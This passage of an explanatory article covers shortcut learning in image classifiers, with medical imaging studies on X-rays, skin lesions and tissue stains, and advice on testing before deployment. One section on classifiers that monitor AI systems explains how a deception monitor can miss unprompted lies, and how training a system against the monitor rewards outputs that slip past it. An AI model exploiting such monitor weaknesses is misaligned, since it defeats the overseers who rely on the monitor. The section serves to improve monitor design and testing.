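| Finetuning | 72.6% | 23.8% |
| Linear probe after training on varied backgrounds | 92.1% | 91.8% |

Training on the labels helped when the data included some exceptions to the correlation, but when there were none, it made accuracy on the worst group much lower than with no training. The class descriptions name the birds, so they give information about the intended feature that perfectly correlated labels don't. SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, gave similar results, with 50.9% for descriptions alone, 21.9% for a probe and 19.4% for finetuning.

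Zaazou and Thomas devised the remedy in the last row of the table. They pasted each bird onto many random backgrounds and averaged the model's activations, so that the differences between backgrounds largely cancelled out. They then trained the model to produce this average for the bird on any background. Training on the same pictures with ordinary class labels reached only 71.4% under complete correlation, so the extra data alone doesn't explain the method's improvement. But the pasted pictures include birds on unusual backgrounds, and a developer has to know in advance that the background is the spurious feature.

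Models that combine vision with a full language model also use shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on questions about pictures, using 124 misleading patterns found in real data. Even the best models often followed the patterns. Finetuning on artificial examples improved the models' answers on patterns they had not seen, but somewhat lowered overall performance.

Vision-language models differ from small networks in that they tend to generalise by shape rather than colour. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) found this tendency when the prompt contained a few examples that fit both a colour rule and a shape rule. The tendency is generally stronger when the examples are pictures than when they are written descriptions. With descriptions, the order in which the text mentions the features also matters. The models'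 weights stay fixed in these tests, so the preference for shape must come from earlier training. Finetuning the same models on green squares and red circles could still produce a colour rule.

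## Using classifiers where errors are costly

Mistakes in medical imaging can hurt people, and there are well-documented cases of classifiers in that field relying on a spurious feature. A more famous case is a military legend, which Neil Fraser retold in 1998. In his version, the Pentagon trained a network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network sorted the first set of photographs perfectly but gave random answers on a second set. It had learned to recognise the weather, because every tank photograph in the first set was taken on a cloudy day and all the others on a sunny one.

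In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman call the story apocryphal. They re-created the failure by finetuning a CLIP model on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark ones. The classifier separated these pictures perfectly, but mixed up tanks and forests when brightness no longer matched the label. They gave no error rates, so their result shows only that such a failure is possible.

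### X-rays that reveal the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of X-rays) than at the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). The researchers trained a network on Mount Sinai and NIH data together and measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without.

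| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did better on the mixture than on either hospital alone. In the mixture, it could improve its performance by giving higher scores to all X-rays from Mount Sinai. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital had an AUC of 0.861.

A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture, but most other parts of an X-ray were also enough to identify the hospital. This result does not prove that the pneumonia network used the same information. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model can represent the hospital or scanner without relying on it.

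A further experiment by Zech and colleagues gives better evidence. They built training sets of 20,000 patients, each with the same number of pneumonia cases, but with the cases split differently between the two hospitals. When 5% of the patients from each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals but was only 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases, so the true value of that last AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.73.

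In the first experiment, the drop from 0.931 on the internal test to 0.815 in Indiana overstates the harm done by combining the hospitals' data. Networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai data alone scored 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana, so combining the data did not make the network worse there. It mainly made the internal test score too optimistic.

### COVID-19 and the source of the picture

Several early COVID-19 classifiers learned from data in which an image's source perfectly predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reconstructed this design with 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. A network trained on this data lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. Simpler models, including a linear classifier on top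 of a pretrained network, had the same problem.

To find out what the network used, the researchers swapped the left/right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four had a larger effect than the marker on the negative X-ray, and none did on the positive one.

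DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on a second dataset, whose positive and negative X-rays all came from the Valencia region, but these networks did poorly on outside data too. The negative X-rays came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

Researchers can look for some shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a detector can separate positive from negative X-rays, the property predicts the label. The paper reports shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts that the detectors do not cover.

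### Pen marks and scale bars on skin

Surgeons often mark suspicious moles with violet ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested whether the ink affects a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 23 melanomas and 107 benign moles before and after marking them, and also made copies of the marked photographs with the ink cropped out.

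| Pictures | Melanomas detected | Benign moles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 |
| With pen marks | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 |
| Marks cropped out | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 |

The lesions were the same in each set, so differences between patients cannot explain the extra false alarms. The researchers suggest that pen marks were more common on melanomas in the training data, which would make a marked benign mole a conflict input. Cropping gave better results than leaving the skin unmarked, so the surrounding skin may also have caused errors.

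Scale bars, the small rulers that some cameras add to a picture, had an even larger effect. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added six bar designs to pictures of 130 lesions. A commercial classifier wrongly flagged 13 of the 107 benign moles when the pictures had no bar. With four of the designs, it flagged between 60 and 107 of them.

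Only two of the six designs significantly lowered the AUC, which depends on how a classifier ranks the lesions. If a scale bar raises every score by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, but many benign moles cross the threshold for a melanoma warning. A test therefore has to use the threshold the clinic will use.

### Chest X-ray models of 2026

Newer models are trained on much larger datasets, and their shortcuts are sometimes harder to measure. One known shortcut arises in detecting pneumothorax (collapsed lung), which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. A classifier that relies on the drain identifies patients who are already being treated.

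*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) tested a medical version of CLIP by training linear probes on its image network. The final probe had an AUC of 0.840 on patients with drains and 0.812 on those without. The paper cites an older network with AUCs of 0.940 and 0.770 on the same public dataset, which suggests a large improvement.

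However, the small gap is weak evidence against a shortcut. If both the sick and the healthy patients in a group have drains, the drains don't help to tell them apart. A classifier that detected only drains would have an AUC of 0.5 in each group, with no gap. The drain labels for healthy patients also came from another network, and Pedersen and colleagues found that three of five pictures they inspected showed a drain despite the label "no drain". The probe was overconfident too.

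Editing a picture allows a more direct test. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray and leaves most of the picture unchanged. Two radiologists judged 93% of the edited pictures realistic. The researchers then added one disease at a time to X-rays with no findings and checked whether classifiers also raised their scores for other diseases.

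Adding one disease to an image raised the scores for other diseases in all the tested models, including two large pretrained ones. In Ark+, the model with the weakest effect, adding a lung mass raised the other scores by 20 to 58 percentile points. Part of the increase may be correct, because the editing tool often changed more than the researchers had asked for. For most other diseases, an enlarged heart also appeared in 35% to 50% of the edited pictures, and for fluid in the lungs it appeared in 92%.

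Adding edited pictures to the training data reduced the unwanted responses and raised the AUC for five of six diseases on data from other hospitals. But each edited picture gained only one disease, and the retrained model then tended to underestimate a disease when another was present. Models trained on far more real X-rays were still more accurate on outside data, even though they responded more to unrelated diseases.

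### Tissue stains from different hospitals

Microscope slides are the closest medical counterpart of the coloured toy shapes. Laboratories stain tissue with dyes to make cells visible, and the colours differ between hospitals. The Camelyon17 dataset contains small pictures of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, which a classifier must label as tumour or normal.

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three of the hospitals. Its AUC was about 0.998 on new pictures from those hospitals and 0.754 on pictures from another one. They then corrected the stain with a standard physical model of how dyes absorb light:

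OD = W·C

OD is the optical density, which measures how much light of each colour the tissue absorbs. W contains the colours of the dyes, and C contains the amount of each dye at each pixel. The correction estimates W for each picture, keeps C, and redraws the picture with the dye colours of one reference picture from the training set. It needs no data from the new hospital beyond the picture itself.

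| Treatment of the pictures | AUC at the new hospital | Standard deviation over five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.754 | 0.059 |
| Stain correction | 0.984 | 0.001 |
| Standardising each picture's colour channels | 0.987 | 0.002 |
| A fixed random colour change | 0.631 | 0.074 |

Standardising the channels worked just as well without using the physics of dyes, so the benefit seems to come from removing the colour differences between pictures. The random change was the same for every picture, so it left those differences in place.

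In Camelyon17, a hospital's stain does not indicate a diagnosis, so pictures from a new hospital contain a new colour, like the blue square, rather than a familiar colour paired with the wrong class, like the red square. This helps to explain why correcting the colour was enough. If one hospital had supplied all the tumours and another all the normal tissue, a classifier could have used any other difference between their slides as a shortcut, even after the colour was corrected.

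Large pretrained models reduce the problem without such corrections. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, trained classifiers to recognise 14 kinds of soft-tissue tumour and similar conditions on slides from one London hospital. They then tested the classifiers on new slides from the same hospital and on 813 slides from a collection stained at 74 institutions. The table gives the average accuracy over the 14 diagnoses for three of the seven models.

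| Model | Same hospital | Many institutions |
|---|---|---|
| TITAN, pretrained on tissue slides | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| UNI-v2, pretrained on tissue slides | 93.9% | 84.2% |
| ResNet-50, no pretraining on tissue slides | 82.1% | 46.6% |

The two test sets contain different patients, so staining may not account for the whole drop. Adding 121 slides from many institutions to the training set significantly improved four of the seven models, including UNI-v2 and the ResNet-50. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compared ten pretrained models and found that they vary widely in how strongly the medical centre affects them, so pretraining on tissue does not guarantee the same protection in every model.

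### What out-of-distribution detectors catch

A developer might try to avoid these errors by sending unfamiliar pictures to a person. An out-of-distribution detector rejects inputs that seem unfamiliar, usually with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. A classifier that abstains when its confidence is low works in a similar way, including one trained with a loss that encourages abstention.

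In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) tested how a spurious correlation affects such detectors. They trained networks on Waterbirds, varying the share of birds on a matching background. They then showed the networks pictures without birds, some of only land or water and others of unrelated scenes or house numbers. The table gives the share of these pictures that the detector wrongly accepted as familiar.

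| Birds on a matching background | Land or water without a bird | Unrelated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

The detector got worse for both kinds of picture as the correlation increased. The networks labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes "waterbird". But the detector accepted most empty landscapes even when the background was uninformative, so the spurious correlation explains only part of the failure. Results for the landscapes varied by about 12 percentage points between training runs.

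Detectors that examine a network's internal features did much better on the unrelated pictures. At a 70% match, a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance from the training classes wrongly accepted 0.8% of these pictures, while one based on the top probability accepted 47.5%. On the empty landscapes, the same two detectors accepted 69.4% and 74.7%. A detector that does well on unrelated pictures can therefore still fail on pictures with a familiar background. Another feature-based detector accepted only 4.3% of the corresponding pictures in a coloured version of MNIST, so the failure is not universal.

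An empty lake is not a conflict input, because it contains no bird. A waterbird in a forest, like the red square, may be harder to detect as unfamiliar because both of its parts appeared in training.

Comparing two classifiers that follow different features, like the two heads in ACE, could flag the red square. Leask and colleagues compared classifiers this way on their tank pictures. The comparison fails if both classifiers rely on the same shortcut, and training two networks from different seeds does not prevent this.

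### Classifiers that monitor AI systems

Developers also train classifiers to detect deception or harm in the outputs or activations of other AI systems. Suppose a developer collects deceptive examples by instructing a model to lie and takes honest ones from ordinary conversations. The two sets differ in their instructions, and probably in tone and topic. This is the same design flaw as taking X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and those of healthy people from another.

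Such a monitor could score perfectly on held-out examples by recognising the instruction to lie, but it would then miss unprompted lies in use. The risk is greater if lying is a weak feature, as it was in the experiments with pairs of text features. An out-of-distribution detector might not help, because an unprompted lie in an ordinary conversation can otherwise resemble the training data.

This shortcut would be exposed by truthful answers that follow an instruction to lie, and by false answers in ordinary conversations where the model had information showing they were false. Both are conflict inputs. The developer can also weaken the correlation in the training data by using the same model, questions and format for both classes, so that they differ as little as possible except in honesty. In the skin studies, researchers created similar pairs by photographing the same mole with and without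 ink.

False alarms also matter. If 100 out of a million answers are deceptive, a monitor that catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the honest answers raises about 10,100 alarms, and only about one in a hundred is correct. People who review the alarms may stop taking them seriously.

Testing a monitor on ordinary outputs is also much less useful if developers later train the monitored system to avoid alarms. That training can reward answers that the monitor misclassifies, including some that were rare during the test, and the measured error rate would then no longer apply.

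### What toy results leave out

A hospital's data may contain many features that nobody has listed, whereas someone who studies coloured squares and circles knows in advance that the features are shape and colour. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays of inpatients from those of emergency patients without error. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one department's X-rays with inverted brightness. Zech and colleagues discovered this only when they inspected the images.

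Toy results also cannot show which features a network will rely on most in a new dataset. Networks often rely on colour more than shape in simple pictures, but a radiologist cannot infer from this whether a network will rely on a metal token more than a faint shadow on a lung. The experiments also do not show how often conflict inputs will occur in a particular hospital or how much harm each mistake will do.

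The designer of a toy classifier also decides which feature is spurious, but in medicine this can be less clear. Technicians use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to travel, so the type of scanner is evidence about a patient's health, but it does not show whether the lungs contain signs of pneumonia. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that forcing a model to ignore such variables can remove a shortcut, useful medical information, or both.

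### Testing before deployment

A developer can first check how well the hospital, scanner or other recorded details predict the label without the image. In the pneumonia study, the hospital alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.861, which would have been a clear warning.

The main test needs conflict inputs for every spurious feature the developer can think of. Real inputs are best, but edited inputs can show what causes an error if the edit changes only one thing. Any edit may disturb a network, so DeGrave and colleagues' random patches are a useful model for a control. People should also inspect the edited images, because an editing tool can make unrequested changes.

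The developer should then report errors separately for each site and for each combination of label and spurious feature, along with the worst-group accuracy. Combining results across sites can hide failures or, as in the pneumonia study, make a classifier look better than it is at any single site.

Testing a classifier on data from new sites can reveal shortcuts that the developer did not think of, such as an unusual scanner, but it will miss a shortcut that works at every site. Doctors in many hospitals use chest drains to treat collapsed lungs, so a classifier that relies on seeing a drain may do well at a new hospital and still miss untreated patients in its emergency department. DeGrave and colleagues give the same warning about patients' sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, which networks could also recognise at new hospitals.

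Training several times with different seeds shows whether the procedure produces similar classifiers each time. On Camelyon17 without stain correction, a single run could have misled the developer about the procedure. The developer must also run the full test on the exact network that will be deployed, and repeat it after any retraining.

### How many conflict inputs are enough

Suppose that a classifier errs on a share p of conflict inputs. The probability that it makes no error on n independent ones is (1 − p)^n. If it makes none, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

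p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, the bound is 0.99%, so a perfect score on 300 inputs supports an error rate below about 1%. The bound is approximately 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs. If the classifier makes any errors, the developer needs a larger test to reach the same 1% bound.

| Errors in the test | Inputs needed for a 1% bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

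The developer has to choose the number of test inputs before seeing the results. A developer who corrects the classifier after finding errors needs new inputs for the next test, because the corrections may work only on the old ones.

Each important group needs its own test sample. The skin classifier detected all 23 pen-marked melanomas, but with so few cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 12%. Its results on 107 benign moles don't narrow that range, because they measure only false alarms.

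The same formula applies to training runs with different seeds. If ten runs all produce acceptable classifiers, up to 26% of future runs could still produce bad ones. This figure depends on the number of runs, so testing on more pictures doesn't reduce it.

The inputs also have to be independent. Suppose a developer tests a deception monitor on 300 conversations, made up of ten variations on each of 30 scenarios. If the monitor always gets either all or none of a scenario's variations right, the test has only 30 independent inputs, and a perfect score supports an error rate below 9.5% rather than below 1%. Three hundred pictures from one scanner can have a similar weakness.

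Finally, the bound applies only to the kind of conflict the developer sampled. If a classifier labelled all 300 benign moles with violet ink correctly, a clinic would still not know how it responds to a scale bar.
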